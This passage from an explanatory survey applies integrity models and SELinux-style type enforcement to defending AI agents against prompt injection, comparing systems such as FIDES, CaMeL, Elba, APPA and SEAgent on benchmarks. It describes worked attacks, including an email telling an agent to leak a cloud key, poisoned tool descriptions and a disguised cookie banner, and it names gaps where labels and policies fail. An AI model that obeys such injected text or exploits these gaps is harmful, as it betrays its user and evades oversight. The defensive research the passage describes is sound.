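All three refer to a cryptographic digest of the same manifest. If anything changes after the checks, the digest no longer matches and the gate blocks the action, so approval for a patch to one version of the code cannot carry over to another.

Typed releases apply Clark and Wilson's rule on untrusted input one field at a time. Effect authority narrows the data part of the triple from "this ledger" to one particular change. Invocation authority replaces the standing right to run a procedure. It would stop Monday's payment because the developer's request didn't authorize one. CXI does not require a second person, though a policy can require a trusted approval. CXI also has no routine check that the ledger as a whole is valid.

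When Santos-Grueiro required only that the model's output match a schema (the right field names and types), values derived from attackers' text reached protected fields in all 192 test cases. CXI blocked them all and admitted the legitimate actions. In another test, with 20 attacks aimed at different weaknesses, field permissions without a record of calls stopped 10, a record of calls without the field checks stopped 8, and full CXI stopped all 20.

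The larger trials used live models. In 400 coding episodes, no action ran without all three kinds of authority, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. Of the rest, 73 failed because the gate could not parse the model's output, 61 because the proposed change had no authorization, and 35 because the authorized change did not solve the task. Another 720 episodes used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted injections. Again, no action ran without full authority, and the agent completed the task safely in 199 episodes, but that figure pools six defense settings, so it gives little indication of how much CXI itself reduces task completion.

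The absence of escapes shows that the gate enforced its policies, but the policies themselves could still be wrong. An audit covering 24 tools and 149 fields initially found 18 problems, nine of them severe, such as payloads that could change a system's behavior but that nobody had marked as doing so. Santos-Grueiro fixed these before the final audit, but another company writing its own policy would have to find its own mistakes. The payment to supplier 2210 would still pass if the validator for that field checked only that the supplier was approved and was owed money.

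### Code that nobody has certified

Clark and Wilson assumed that a company had a modest number of procedures, each reviewed once and then used many times. An agent may write a new script for each task, run it once and discard it. Nobody can certify scripts at that rate, and the agent can't certify its own, because the model doesn't allow whoever certifies a procedure to run it.

A machine can certify a narrower property, such as which kinds of access a program uses. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime from Amazon in which agents add tools to their own collection by writing programs in Lean, a language whose compiler also checks proofs. A program's type lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or fetching web pages, and the program won't compile if it uses a kind that isn't listed. When the agent next starts, the runtime offers the program as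 a tool only if the agent already has all the listed access. Writing new programs therefore gives the agent no additional authority.

This is a weaker property than Clark and Wilson's. It limits what a program can access, but doesn't ensure that the program uses that access correctly. If the agent could write to the ledger, a program that passed L3M's checks could fill it with nonsense. Eisenach and colleagues make the same point about patches. They add that they have argued for and tested the full confinement of a malicious program, but have not proved it.

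The restriction also reduces what an agent can do. On 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, L3M agents with a shell solved 41.7% within three attempts. Agents whose tools were each either reversible or limited in reach in advance solved 27.0%, and 24.3% without the self-written programs. Claude Code, with its permission checks off, solved 59.5%, though Eisenach and colleagues had not yet tuned L3M.

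L3M still relies on a person to certify build scripts. The agent may edit a script, but the runtime stores the person's approval as a hash of the exact bytes they read, so any edit invalidates the approval. This prevents the approval from applying to code that nobody has seen, but the person has to reread the script after every change.

Endorsement needs particular care when agents write code, because a script based on the stranger's email could itself mark that email as trustworthy. The memory-poisoning paper therefore requires that someone who controls only low-integrity data cannot cause a label to be raised. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), a small programming language for agents, endorsement is an explicit operation that a reviewer can find in the code. The language's security theorem covers programs that a model generates at run time, but it cannot show that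 a particular endorsement was wise.

For the ledger, the company can still use Clark and Wilson's model much as designed. The ways to post a payment are few and rarely change, so people can review `post_payment` once and let any script the agent writes call it. The production branch is different because the agent submits new code. A procedure can reject a patch that touches forbidden files, disables the tests or adds an installation script, as CXI's does, and it can require approval from someone other than the author. No procedure can meet the "every possible input" standard for the patch's behavior, so a subtle fault in a permitted file will get through unless the tests or the reviewer catch it.

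## Integrity labels on what an agent reads

Under Biba's low-water mark, the developer's agent can read a web page about the failing build, but then can't save the repair. Several recent systems keep Biba's rule but apply it to individual pieces of data. They label each piece and keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls, so reading one page no longer lowers the whole agent's integrity level. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Microsoft's FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System).

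### Labels inside the agent loop

FIDES has two integrity labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U, so information may flow from trusted to untrusted but not back. FIDES puts trusted things at the bottom of the order, where Biba put them at the top, but the permitted flows are the same. FIDES also has two confidentiality labels, L for public and H for secret, with L ⊑ H.

Every piece of data carries one label of each kind. The developer's request is (T, L), her cloud key is (T, H), a public web page is (U, L), and a stranger's private email to her is (U, H). When data mix, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. This operation is called the join, written ⊔:

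(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H).

A context that holds the key and the web page is therefore both secret and untrusted. Two confidentiality labels are too few for an office, so FIDES can also label data with the set of people who may read it. The join of two such labels is the intersection of the sets. If Ana, Ben and the developer may read one document, and only Ana and the developer may read another, then only Ana and the developer may read a summary of both.

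In the agent loop, the labels work as follows:

1. The user's request and the system's instructions start as (T, L). Each tool labels the data it returns.
2. The context's label is the join of the labels of all the messages in it.
3. Whatever the model outputs, including a tool call, takes the context's label.
4. Before a tool runs, the runtime checks the labels of the call and its arguments against that tool's policy.
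5. If the tool runs, its result takes the join of the labels of the call, the arguments and everything the tool read.

Giving the output the whole context's label is cautious, since most of the context may not have affected the output. Costa and colleagues mention looser methods that try to find the messages that did affect it and join only their labels, but FIDES doesn't use these methods.

The policies come from two rules. A tool with real consequences may run only if the model requested it from a trusted context, and a stricter version requires trusted arguments too. A tool that sends data may run only if every recipient is permitted to read the data.

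A tool that sends data can require an agent to satisfy both rules or only one. If one is enough, an agent in a trusted context may send out secret data, on the assumption that the user meant it to. That assumption would have been wrong in Anthropic's phishing exercise. FIDES treats user messages as trusted, so a tool that required only one rule would have let the agent send out the employee's cloud credentials. Requiring both rules would have blocked this if someone had labeled the credentials as secret.

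Costa and colleagues call an ordinary agent loop the basic planner. Adding these labels to it only brings back the low-water mark.

### Hiding text and extracting values

Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023 as a way around this. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. FIDES builds on the pattern with two primitives.

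The first one hides data. When a tool returns something that would make the context less trusted, the runtime stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Suppose a user wants her three latest emails sent to a colleague as a chat message. The planner calls `send_message` with the variable's name as the text, and the runtime fills in the emails as it makes the call. The call is trusted because nothing untrusted influenced the decision to make it. Only the message is untrusted, and a policy can allow an untrusted message while requiring a trusted recipient. FIDES hides only the data that would make the context less trusted, so the planner may still see an email's date while the subject and body stay in variables.

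The second primitive extracts a value. The planner sends a question and some variables to a quarantined model and specifies the type of answer it wants, such as yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text. The software restricts the quarantined model's output to that type. FIDES then adds the type to the label, ordered by how much information it can hold:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among eight options carries at most three, so neither has room for an instruction. A policy can therefore allow a small value from an untrusted source where it would block a string. This is a form of endorsement based on the value's size, and it does not check whether the value is correct.

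### The five steps again

With only two labels, levels 3 and 2 of the earlier example become trusted, and level 1, which covers anything a stranger can write, becomes untrusted.

| Step | Low-water mark | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the user's request | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2. Read a project file | Allowed | Allowed |
| 3. Read a web page | Allowed, agent drops to 1 | Allowed, page goes into a variable and the context stays trusted |
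| 4. Write to the project | **Blocked** | Allowed, if the policy accepts where the new text came from |
| 5. Send mail | **Blocked** | Allowed |

In the fourth step, if the planner can work out the fix from the project files, it writes the code itself and everything is trusted. If the page recommends a different version of some library, the planner can ask the quarantined model to pick that version from a list of eight. The policy may accept the answer, but whoever wrote the page could still choose an old version with a known flaw.

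The planner could also copy a code sample from the page into the project through a variable. Many of the policies in the FIDES evaluation, including the one for sending money, would allow this kind of copying because they check the label of the call but not the labels of its arguments. Since the next build will run the copied code, the developer needs the stricter policy, which also checks the arguments' labels.

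The same applies to Monday's mail. The stranger's message goes into a variable, and only the quarantined model reads the line about the cloud key. The line may fool that model completely, but the model has no tool for opening the key or posting it anywhere.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Hiding works best when the planner doesn't need to know what it has hidden. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls, with a single final response, would solve it whatever the data contain. If *A*(*d*) is the set of sequences that solve the task for data *d*, the condition is

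⋂ *A*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible *d*.

Forwarding three emails is a data-independent task. So is summarizing them first, although the agent then needs the quarantined model. "Do the things on my to-do list" is data-dependent, because the agent can't choose the tool calls before reading the list.

For a data-dependent task, the planner can open the variable and lose its trusted context or, if it can list the possible answers in advance, ask for a small typed answer. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, an agent checks recent emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, adds it to the calendar. The planner asks a yes-or-no question, reads the answer, and has the quarantined model pass the date and names directly to the calendar tool. A stranger can still put a false meeting in the calendar, but can't make the agent do anything else.

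The developer's request is partly data-dependent. If her own build log shows which file is at fault, the planner only needs the email to settle one or two narrow questions. But if a colleague has written three paragraphs explaining a subtle fault, no list of options will capture the explanation, and the planner has to read the email to use it.

### What the checks cost on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack) and 36 attacker goals for its planted injections. Costa and colleagues had to add labels to the benchmark, and marked a field as untrusted if it ever contained an injection.

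With policy checks off, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 21 against FIDES. With checks on, none succeeded against either. (AgentDojo's own scoring recorded a few, for instance by counting a blocked call as a success.) The checks provide the guarantee, then, and the hiding makes the checks bearable. The share of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over the four settings, shows by how much:

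| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, checks off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, checks off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic planner, checks on | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50.0% | 60.8% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic planner, by about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. With the checks off, handling variables reduced task completion by only 6.3 points with o1, but by 23.7 with GPT-4o, which often failed to use the quarantined model when it should have.

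For someone whose agent has no protection today, the relevant gap is instead between the first and last rows, which is 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1. Much of it comes from data-dependent tasks, which make up over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks but only 5% of the workspace ones. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

### CaMeL and plans written in advance

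CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates the two models more strictly. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in restricted Python, using only the user's request. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and attaches tags to the values that the quarantined model extracts. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they work more like labels. At each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that decides whether the call may go ahead. The FIDES planner chooses one call at a time and can open a variable, but CaMeL's planner can do neither, so its original program must cover every case.

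*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's performance loss on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. Two reruns with newer models found a large loss once the policies were on. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs without policy checks and 18 with them. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova tried four models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the 21 Slack tasks. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks without policies and 4 to 6 with them. The loss persists with better models because the policies forbid some steps that the tasks require.

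Garby and colleagues also sorted the banking attacks by what stops them. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the injection needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan written for that task, such as a payment when the user asked for a summary. Planning before reading generally defeats these attacks without any labels. Only the other 47 pairs test the policies, so a system with a weak policy can still get a near-perfect total score on AgentDojo.

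Their own agent, Randori, completed 36 of the 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and enforcement on. It does this by letting the planner write endorsements into its program before the planner has seen any outside data. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on the same test case. In that case, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker has replaced the file. Without endorsement the attack fails, but so does the legitimate task. Labels can't distinguish the attack from the task here because the user has told the agent to obey untrusted text, so the only remaining check is whether the payment looks right.

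Planning in advance is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write out branches for everything it might find, such as a cookie banner or a login page. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models working normally. An attacker can't add a step to such a plan but can choose among its branches. In one attack, an advertisement was disguised as a cookie banner, and the agent clicked it because the plan had a branch for closing cookie banners. A policy on the click tool is little help, since a click might close a banner or delete a file.

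### Lowering only part of the agent

Zhou and colleagues take a less rigid approach. In their system, Elba, the model writes short programs in Haskell, whose type checker can reject a program for having effects its type doesn't permit. An existing Haskell library keeps a running label for each computation. Their policy for Slack is explicitly a low-water mark, in which a model that reads untrusted data has its privilege lowered to that of the data's source.

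The main agent can keep its integrity label by starting a subagent to do the reading. The subagent's label drops instead, and it returns a sealed result that the main agent can pass on without opening. FIDES's quarantined model has no tools, but Elba's subagent keeps its tools and loses only the calls its new label forbids. On Monday, a subagent that had read the stranger's email could do roughly what the stranger could do.

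With policies on, Elba completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but took about three times as long to run. Zhou and colleagues also found that AgentDojo's standard injections no longer reveal much, because all four models resisted every one of them on the Slack tasks, in both systems, even with policies off. So they simulated the worst case by making each subagent that met an injection carry it out. Without policies, between 16% and 42% of these injections succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none succeeded in 2,940 runs. This is much better evidence than zero successful injections on the ordinary benchmark, because it doesn't depend on the model resisting them. In this test, the agents completed 40–48% of the tasks with policies on, compared with 67–76% without them.

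*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary agent loops. When the agent needs to read something untrusted, the runtime starts a temporary copy of the conversation. The copy reads the material, returns an answer in a fixed form, and disappears, while the original conversation keeps its label. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected episodes, and the agents completed between 64% and 91% of their tasks. Kravchenko and colleagues note that a hijacked copy can still return a false answer that the form permits.

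APPA also checks the label that a call would produce, not just the current one. One of its test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. The context contains nothing secret before the call, so a check on the current label would pass, and the label would change only after the ledger had been sent.

### Fewer questions for the user

The comparisons so far count a blocked action as a failure. In practice the agent could ask the user for approval, and many agents without labels already do so before every consequential action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that a fair comparison should measure how often each design has to interrupt the user. They count the approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes, and the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals each.

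An ordinary agent using OpenAI's o3-mini needed about 48 approvals in total on AgentDojo. Adding labels and policy checks reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19. The ordinary agent completed 24% of the tasks without any approvals, and FIDES completed 50%.

Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies and must justify opening a variable before it can. It completed 59% of the tasks without approvals. With another model, o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19 versus 37) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73% versus 76%).

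Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text, whereas FIDES could only request approval for individual calls. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But a user who endorses the email without noticing a hidden instruction has also approved whatever the agent does because of it. Kolluri and colleagues did not measure this risk in their experiments, which counted interruptions in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would answer correctly.

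### Who assigns the labels

All of these guarantees depend on correct labels. An email's sender and recipients are a reasonable guess at who may read it, but Costa and colleagues note that people may have shared it more widely. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, which would let the developer trust her colleagues' mail more than a stranger's. Authentication would not help if an attacker had taken over a colleague's account, or if the colleague had pasted in text from somewhere else.

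Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, now includes FIDES as an experimental feature for Python. The documentation describes an attack much like the developer's, in which a public report of a broken build ends with an instruction to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. The agent may read both the report and the file, but reading the file makes the context private, and the commenting tool accepts only public data. The software blocks the comment or asks the user, depending on a setting.

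That result requires a label on the tool that reads files. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its output as untrusted and public. Microsoft calls this secure by default, but it is secure only for integrity. Public is the most permissive confidentiality label, so secrets from an unlabeled tool would pass the check on the commenting tool. Developers can test a set of labels before relying on it by using a mode that records violations without blocking anything. APPA treats a missing label as unknown and refuses any call that depends on it until an approved procedure has supplied one.

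Tool descriptions need labels too, because an outside company may have written them and the planner reads them before it does anything else. FIDES treats them as trusted. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious app could use its description to manipulate the planner of an earlier system that made the same assumption. ACE's planner never sees the descriptions. It plans with generic tools such as "email sender", and a separate step matches these to the installed apps and checks the finished plan against the flow rules before anything runs.

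### What the labels do not track

FIDES tracks data that the agent copies from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent reads a secret report and then posts in a public channel only when the news is bad, the post reveals that the news is bad even if its text is harmless. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow. Costa and colleagues decided not to block implicit flows, because that would mean banning almost every public action after the agent has read a secret.

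CaMeL tries to track some implicit flows, but Garby and colleagues found a leak it misses. A program first sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only in a branch that runs when the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the branch never runs, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, and a later line can send an email that depends on the variable's value. Garby and colleagues' own language has a machine-checked proof that rules out this kind of leak. An outsider would find the leak hard to exploit in CaMeL, because the planner writes the program before it reads anything the outsider wrote. The leak matters more if the planner itself is working against the user.

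Labels also don't stop an injection from corrupting an answer. One AgentDojo attack tries to make a travel assistant recommend a particular place as "incredibly gorgeous". An email could also make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Neither attack needs a tool call, so no policy check applies. The label stays attached to the text, so the software can show the user that the text came from an untrusted source. But if the developer reads in a summary of the weekend's mail that the fix is to turn off a security check, she may well type that instruction herself, and FIDES will treat it as trusted.

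A program can do better when the answer has to come from a known source. Zhou and colleagues had agents compile bibliographies and used Haskell's types to ensure every entry came from a computer science database. None of the 925 citations had a false author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 citations wrong, even with no attacker involved.

The last assumption is that the model can be trusted. FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia all trust the planner, so they treat any call it makes from a clean context as trusted, whether or not the user wanted it. Like Biba's rules, their labels therefore don't protect against a planner that goes wrong without any untrusted input. Kravchenko and colleagues instead treat the model as untrusted throughout. In APPA, the model can't forge an approval or alter a call after someone has approved it. But it can still make any call the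 policy already permits, so protecting the project from a bad planner requires a rule limiting which files the agent may change, whatever it has read.

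## Type enforcement, from SELinux to tool calls

Type enforcement limits the developer's agent according to which program it is, whereas integrity labels limit it according to what it has read. The limits of type enforcement therefore hold even when a planner goes wrong without any untrusted input. Earl Boebert of Honeywell and Richard Kain of the University of Minnesota proposed the method in 1985, in *A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies*, which NIST reprinted in its report on the 1987 integrity workshop. They had first used a version of Biba's levels in the secure computer they were designing, the Secure Ada Target, but abandoned it because the levels couldn't describe one of the simplest structures a secure system needs.

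### Assured pipelines

That structure is the assured pipeline, in which data going from one place to another must pass through a particular program. Boebert and Kain's example was a printer on a military system, where every page must show its classification at the top and bottom. A program called the labeller adds these markings to the text, and an output module drives the printer. This is secure only if no text can reach the printer without going through the labeller, no program can change the markings afterwards, and the labeller adds the right ones.

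If marked and unmarked text have the same integrity level, Biba's rules treat them alike, so a hostile program can alter the markings before the text reaches the printer. Giving marked text a lower level doesn't help, because programs at the higher level can still write to it. If marked text has the higher level, the labeller must read lower-level data and write higher-level data, which the rules forbid. The designers would have to exempt the labeller and then prove that no hostile program could run with the exemption.

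Levels cannot enforce this pipeline because their order is transitive. If information may flow from unmarked text to marked text, and from marked text to the printer, it may also flow straight from unmarked text to the printer. The pipeline has to allow the first two flows and forbid the third.

Boebert and Kain replaced the order with a table. Each process belongs to a domain, each object has a type, and the table lists what every domain may do to every type. For the printer, it looks like this:

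| Domain | Unmarked text | Marked text |
|---|---|---|
| User programs | Read, write | None |
| Labeller | Read | Read, write |
| Output module | None | Read |

A second table controls which domain may call which. User programs may call the labeller, and the labeller may call the output module, but user programs may not call the output module.

Anyone can check most of the pipeline by reading the first table, which shows that only the labeller can write marked text and that the output module can read only marked text. One must still show that the labeller's code looks up the right marking and finds the top and bottom of each page, but this task is small enough for a formal proof. Boebert and Kain settled for inspecting and testing the output module, whose code depends heavily on the hardware.

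The same method can reproduce Biba's strict integrity and ring policies, with one type for each level. But because type enforcement gives up transitivity, someone has to follow every chain of permitted reads and writes through the table to learn whether information can get from the cloud key to the internet. With levels, one comparison shows whether it can get there by any route.

Pipelines are common where two networks meet. *Security Anti-Pattern* (2008), a blog post about the guards that filter data between them, argues that secrecy levels are pointless in a guard because its own processes need an exemption from them. A type enforcement policy can let the incoming process write to a virus scanner and let only the scanner write to the outgoing process.

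### A policy for the developer's agent

The US National Security Agency built type enforcement into Linux as SELinux, which Fedora and Android later adopted. Loscocco and Smalley (2001), in *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System*, describe the design. Every process and object carries a security context, a label made up of a user identity, a role and a type. The type does most of the work, and a domain is simply the type of a process. A process of type *t*ₛ may use permission *p* on an object of type *t*ₒ and class *c* (a file, a directory, a network socket) if and only if

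*p* ∈ *M*(*t*ₛ, *t*ₒ, *c*),

where *M* is the table. The kernel refuses everything that the table doesn't list. According to Loscocco and Smalley, in *Meeting Critical Security Objectives with Security-Enhanced Linux* (2001), the first version had about 140 permissions for 28 classes of object. That is fine enough to let a file-transfer server append to a log without letting it overwrite earlier entries.

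A short policy for the developer's laptop could look like this. A working one would need many more lines, for example to let programs load shared libraries.

```
type_transition user_t agent_exec_t:process agent_t;
allow user_t  agent_exec_t:file { read execute };
allow user_t  agent_t:process transition;
allow agent_t agent_exec_t:file entrypoint;

allow agent_t project_t:dir  { read search write add_name remove_name };
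allow agent_t project_t:file { create read write unlink
                               execute execute_no_trans };
allow agent_t web_port_t:tcp_socket name_connect;
allow agent_t broker_t:unix_stream_socket connectto;

allow broker_t secret_t:file read;
allow broker_t project_t:file read;
allow broker_t { web_port_t mail_port_t }:tcp_socket name_connect;

neverallow ~broker_t secret_t:file read;
```

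Each `allow` line specifies a domain, a type, a class of object and the permitted operations. The agent (`agent_t`) may read, change and run project files. It may connect to the web, which it needs for browsing and for reaching a hosted model. It may also send requests to a broker, a separate trusted program that uses the developer's credentials to do tasks for the agent, such as reading mail and pushing code. The cloud key and the passwords for mail and code hosting have the type `secret_t`.

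The first four lines handle the domain transition, which moves the agent out of the developer's domain, `user_t`. When her shell starts the agent's program file, the `type_transition` line makes the kernel switch the new process to `agent_t`. The shell needs permission to make that switch, and the `entrypoint` permission restricts which program files can be used to enter the new domain. Loscocco and Smalley added the `entrypoint` check because most processes are allowed to run the dynamic loader, a system program that starts other programs. Without the check, a process could use the loader to run code of its choice in a privileged domain.

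No line in the policy lets `agent_t` switch to `user_t` or `broker_t`, so every command the agent runs, including a script it has just written, stays in `agent_t`. The Clark–Wilson model did not handle uncertified scripts well, but here we know that a script can't open the key even if nobody has certified it.

The `neverallow` line makes the policy compiler reject the whole policy if any `allow` line would let a domain other than `broker_t` read a secret. It grants no access itself. Loscocco and Smalley describe an early form of this, a file of assertions that must hold for a policy to be valid. The line protects the developer from later edits, such as a colleague giving the agent access to `secret_t` to get rid of an error message. It also applies to her own shell, so she has to use the broker too.

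### One refused access

On Monday the stranger's email persuades the agent to print the cloud key with the command `cat`. The kernel handles the attempt as follows:

1. `cat` starts in `agent_t` and asks the kernel to open the file. The kernel works out which file the path refers to.
2. Before opening it, the kernel reaches a hook, a point in its code that passes the request to SELinux.
3. SELinux takes the labels of the process and the file, which the kernel stores as short numbers standing for the full security contexts.
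4. It looks for this pair of labels, and the class "file", in a cache of earlier decisions.
5. If the cache has no entry, SELinux asks the security server, the part of the kernel that holds the policy. The server translates the numbers into contexts, consults the rules and returns all the permissions for that pair, which go into the cache.
6. The table gives `agent_t` no permissions on `secret_t` files, so the kernel returns "permission denied".

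This sequence comes from Flask, a research operating system that Spencer, Smalley and colleagues built to support many kinds of policy and described in *The Flask Security Architecture* (1999). The security server makes policy decisions and the rest of the system enforces them, so an administrator can change the policy without rewriting the code that manages files or sockets.

*Linux Security Module Framework* explains that Linux places its hooks between a program's initial request and the disk, where the full details are available. When the program first makes the request, the kernel has only a path name, and an attacker may be able to point that name at a different file between the check and the opening. The kernel has discarded the path by the time the request reaches the disk. SELinux also attaches the label to the file itself, so the agent gains nothing by reaching the key through a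 link or another folder.

Ordinary Unix checks permissions when a program opens a file, and the program keeps its access even if the owner later withdraws permission. SELinux checks again at each read and write, so if the developer removes a permission while the agent is running, the change applies to files the agent already has open. The 2001 version had an exception, similar to LOMAC's, for files already mapped into memory, which a program could keep using after the policy changed.

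### What a hijacked agent can still do

The policy protects the key from the agent however persuasive the email is, but a hijacked agent can still misuse every right in its row of the table. The same was true of `sendmail`, a mail server that Loscocco and Smalley confined in their sample policy. An intruder who took it over would get only its listed permissions, but those included changing and deleting the files in the mail queue.

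The developer's agent can still delete the project, fill it with bugs, or post the source code to any web address. SELinux can restrict connections by address as well as by port, but an agent that browses the web needs to reach sites that nobody listed in advance.

A slower attack is to leave code for someone else to run. A build script can't reach the key or the developer's tax returns while it runs in `agent_t`. If she later runs the same script from her own shell, it runs in `user_t` and can read the tax returns. To guard against a similar danger, Loscocco and Smalley's sample policy forbids the administrator's domain from running programs that ordinary users created. The developer could add a rule that moves any project program she starts into a restricted domain. The rule would miss commands such as `python build.py`, though, because the kernel starts Python, which then reads the script.

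The hijacked agent can also send requests to the broker. The table allows the broker to read secrets and talk to the agent, so it would not stop a badly written broker from replying with the key. The `neverallow` line doesn't prevent this either, since it rules out only direct reads. The broker should therefore offer a few narrow operations, such as pushing a named branch, and never return a credential. Even then, the agent can ask it to push sabotaged code, which makes the broker a confused deputy.

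An assured pipeline gives some protection here. Suppose a scanner in its own domain reads the project, looks for passwords and forbidden changes, and writes approved copies with the type `release_t`. The broker loses its right to read `project_t`:

| Domain | `project_t` | `release_t` | `secret_t` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `agent_t` | Read, write | None | None |
| `scanner_t` | Read | Read, write | None |
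| `broker_t` | None | Read | Read |

The broker can now push only what the scanner wrote, and the agent can't alter the approved copy. But no type enforcement table can ensure that the scanner recognizes a harmful change.

### What the kernel cannot distinguish

In Loscocco and Smalley's sample policy, the mail queue was a set of local files. SELinux has separate permissions for `read` and `unlink` (delete), so it could let a program read those files but not delete them. The developer's mail, however, is on a remote server, and SELinux's network permissions cover actions such as connecting, sending and receiving. Reading a message and deleting one both involve sending a command over a connection that the kernel has already allowed, and encryption usually hides the command. The policy can therefore only give the broker access to the whole mailbox or to none of it.

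Spencer and colleagues described the general problem when they argued against security layers that only intercept a program's requests. Such a layer can control only the operations and information flows that the interface exposes. A system call exposes the name of a local file, but nothing about the contents of a remote mailbox. The kernel also cannot separate tools that run inside one process. If the agent's runtime handles both the calendar and payments, both tools run in the runtime's domain with the same rights.

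The designers expected other programs to make the finer distinctions. Loscocco and Smalley suggest that a database could query the security server about individual records, while the kernel prevents other programs from bypassing the database. Spencer and colleagues thought the design would also suit middleware, although there it would still be exposed to weaknesses in the underlying operating system. For an agent, such a check fits naturally at the tool call, where reading a message and deleting it have different names.

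### SEAgent's rules for tools

SEAgent, published by Ji and Wu in January 2026, puts a mandatory check at that point. They define privilege escalation as any action outside *T*_q, the smallest set of actions needed for the user's request *q*. Nobody knows *T*_q in advance, so SEAgent monitors for suspicious flows of information instead of enforcing the definition directly.

For each request, SEAgent builds a graph of the user, the agents, the tool calls and any document databases that the agents search. An arrow records that information passed from one to another. If an agent reads a text message and then tries to uninstall an app, the graph has a path from the messaging tool, through the agent, to the uninstall tool. SEAgent checks such paths using these attributes:

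| Attribute | Values | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Local, external, physical | Tools |
| Action | Read, write, execute | Tools |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high | Tools |
| Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered | Tool results, agents, databases |
| Privacy | General, personal | Tool results, databases |

Ji and Wu label the AgentDojo tool that fetches mail with the action "read" and the one that deletes mail with "execute". A rule can therefore allow one and refuse the other, which the kernel could not do.

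Each rule gives a path, a condition on the attributes along it, and an action (allow, deny or ask). The main rule in the tests denies any path from tool *A* to tool *B* if *A*'s result is external and unfiltered and *B* writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Another stops highly sensitive personal data from reaching the email tool. The remaining two stop unfiltered databases and unverified agents from triggering any tool above low sensitivity, even through a trusted agent.

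SEAgent checks its rules from most to least specific and applies the first match. If no rule matches, it allows the call, whereas SELinux denies any access that no rule permits. When the action is "ask", the user sees the path and can block the call, allow it once, or always allow that pattern, which adds a permanent rule that takes priority over the original. An "ask" rule is therefore not fully mandatory, because the user can override it in the middle of a task. The four rules in the tests were all "deny" rules, which don't give the user this choice.

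SEAgent's main rule is close to Biba's low-water mark and has the same drawback. Writing to the project would probably count as moderately sensitive, so SEAgent would block Monday's repair once the agent had read the stranger's email.

SEAgent limits label creep by clearing the agent's context and the graph after each request. A separate model then selects the earlier messages and tool results that the next request needs. It returns only their index numbers, so it can't rewrite them, and SEAgent restores each item's origin in the new graph. If the developer's next request depends on the stranger's email, SEAgent restores the "unfiltered" label along with the text.

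### How SEAgent performed

Ji and Wu compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that gives each tool its own isolated model. They tested on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected instructions for which they labeled 80 tools. They also adapted InjecAgent to put the malicious text in a document database. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

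| Test | Unprotected | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, harmful tool call | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, poisoned database | 50–80% | 3–55% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | 39% | 0.8% | 0% |

On InjecAgent, SEAgent's rules were triggered about as often as attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, so the zeros reflect blocked calls and not just refusals by the model. For attacks between agents, Ji and Wu had no large benchmark and relied on a case study. In it, a web-search agent from an outside developer carried a hidden instruction to ask a smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent blocked the unlocking because the path began with an unverified agent.

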